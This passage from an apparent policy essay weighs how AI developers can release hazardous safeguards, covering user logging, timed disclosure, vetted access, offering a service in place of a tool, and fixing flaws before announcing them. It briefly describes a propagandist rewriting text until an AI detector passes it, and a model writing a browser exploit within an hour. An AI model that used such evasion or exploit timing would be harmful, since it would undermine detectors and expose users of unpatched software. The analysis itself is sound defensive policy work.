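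The records could also serve purposes the company never intended. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 in June 2026, reliable identity checks could have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. But the ban would then have inconvenienced American voters less, which might make a government more willing to impose such bans. That same month, OpenAI gave the authorities details of the partners it had chosen for GPT-5.6, so there was already a precedent for governments obtaining information about trusted users.

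Logs can expose companies as well as individuals. A thief who copied the logs of a security firm's requests could get a list of its clients' unrepaired flaws without running the model. Deleting the logs after 30 days limits the loss, but many flaws take longer to repair.

The provider can reduce these dangers by collecting less data, separating names from requests and limiting which employees can see the data. Each step makes it harder to investigate a suspicious user. For example, an attack spread across ten accounts looks like ten harmless conversations to someone who can't tell that one person owns all the accounts.

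### Making a safeguard less dangerous

#### Timed disclosure

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maker before they tell the public. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw, and a deadline for publication discourages delay. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes how OpenAI applied this idea to GPT-2, whose staged release the company called "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

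The comparison works only if someone can repair the problem before the deadline, as a company can when its software has a flaw. No similar fix can stop fake news from fooling the public. The paper observes that ideas from computer security especially suit arguments for prompt and full disclosure, and that the teams behind later language models, including Grover, relied on them. Those ideas are a poorer guide in biology, where a repair may not exist.

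Even in software, AI's pace also makes timed disclosure harder. A short deadline exposes users of projects whose maintainers are overwhelmed, as many already were in 2026, while a long one gives attackers with their own models more time to find the same flaw. The best deadline depends on how fast each project can fix flaws and get users to install the fixes, so any single deadline will be too short for some projects and too long for others.

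#### Vetted access to the safeguard

IBBIS controls who can see the DNA screening data, much as the trusted access programmes control who can use the strongest cyber models. In 2019, Grover's makers similarly published the smaller versions but gave the largest only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them by the time Zellers described the arrangement. He called the process "far from ideal", because checking each applicant took a lot of time and his group had made up the rules by itself. Another group could release a stronger generator the next day under different rules.

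Zellers wanted the research community to agree on common rules, and hoped they would discourage "premature release of attacks without accompanied defenses". This is close to conditional release, but Grover was both the attack and the defence, so requiring researchers to release the two together wouldn't have kept the attack from anyone. Vetting recipients could have limited who got the model, as long as none of them leaked it.

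Vetting recipients doesn't work for a safeguard that everyone needs. Microsoft can't give a Windows fix only to trustworthy people, since that would leave its other customers unprotected. Vetting is more practical for DNA screening because far fewer organisations need the data. But a small DNA company that IBBIS doesn't know may have to wait for it, and a criminal who wants to avoid screening would look for such a supplier.

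#### A service instead of a tool

A provider can give people protection without giving them the thing that produces it. When Anthropic scans open-source projects with Mythos and reports the flaws, the maintainers benefit from the model without having it. A DNA synthesis company tells customers only whether it will fill their order and never shows them its list of dangerous sequences.

Repeated use can still reveal what a service misses. A propagandist who can submit unlimited text to a detector can rewrite an article until it passes, or train a model to do the rewriting. The provider can limit the number of tries and look for suspicious patterns, but it then has to identify users and keep records, which brings back the problem of surveillance. A DNA company is harder to probe this way because each order costs money, needs a delivery address and may prompt questions if the software flags it.

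Some defenders also can't rely on a service. A company may be unwilling to send secret code to an outsider, and a victim may need its own tool during an attack, as Hugging Face did. These are good reasons to give some defenders the tool itself, but they apply to far fewer people than a public download would reach.

#### Repair before announcement

The DNA study shows how to repair a weakness before announcing it. The researchers kept quiet while the screening companies updated their software, then published. This was practical because only a small number of companies provide the screening, and their customers didn't have to install anything. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, names only four commercial DNA companies as testing partners.

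Software makers can do the same when they run the software themselves, as when a company fixes a flaw in its own website before anyone outside knows about it. But when a program is on millions of other people's computers, the company has to send out a new version to deliver the fix, and attackers get it too. Leaving the fix out of the public notes doesn't help much, since attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and users may put off an update that doesn't sound urgent.

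The problem is even harder for open-source projects. Mozilla's developers put a fix into Firefox's public source code before they release the new version. The median wait was 19 days for the flaws in Anthropic's test. Mythos wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, so an attacker with the model could have had a working exploit 18 days before users could install the repaired version. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to about weekly, which shortens this gap but doesn't close it.

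A more lasting approach is to prevent whole classes of flaw. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical software in languages such as Rust, which rule out many common memory errors, and using hardware protections that block certain kinds of attack. An attacker who studies such a change learns that the old program may have had memory errors, but not where to find one. The drawback is that rewriting a large program can take years.

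### Judging the safeguard as a release of its own

A developer should judge a hazardous safeguard the same way as the capability it accompanies, by asking whether it prevents more harm than it causes. If it does, they should then ask whether a less dangerous form could give people most of the protection. The table compares, in the invented units used earlier, three ways of providing a flaw-finding tool as a safeguard.

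| Form | Harm prevented | Harm added (*K*) | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that anyone can download | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Tool for vetted defenders | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| Service that finds flaws and suggests repairs | 65 | 5 | 60 |

All three forms prevent more harm than they add, so a developer that asked only the first question might publish the tool and feel justified. But the service has three times the net benefit of publishing the tool, even though it prevents the least harm. If the service were so slow that it prevented only 50 units of harm, its net benefit would drop to 45, and giving the tool to vetted defenders would be better.

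As with any marginal risk, both estimates depend on what people can already do. If nobody yet has a model that can write convincing news, a detector prevents no harm, and publishing a generator to serve as that detector would create the problem it was meant to solve. The answer can also change quickly. Publishing an exploit that helps companies test whether a fix works might do more harm than good on the day the fix comes out, when few people have installed it, but be worthwhile a year later.

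The developer must also count harm to people who get no benefit from the safeguard. A company that uses a public tool that finds software flaws to fix its own product may gain from the release, while a hospital that can't install fixes as quickly only becomes easier to attack. If the developer adds these effects together, the total can look good because the company is large, even though the hospital is worse off.

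When every form of a safeguard would add more harm than it prevents, the developer should leave it out and compare the remaining options again. If the capability is too dangerous to release without the safeguard, the developer has to withhold the capability, because a safeguard that makes matters worse can't justify the release.
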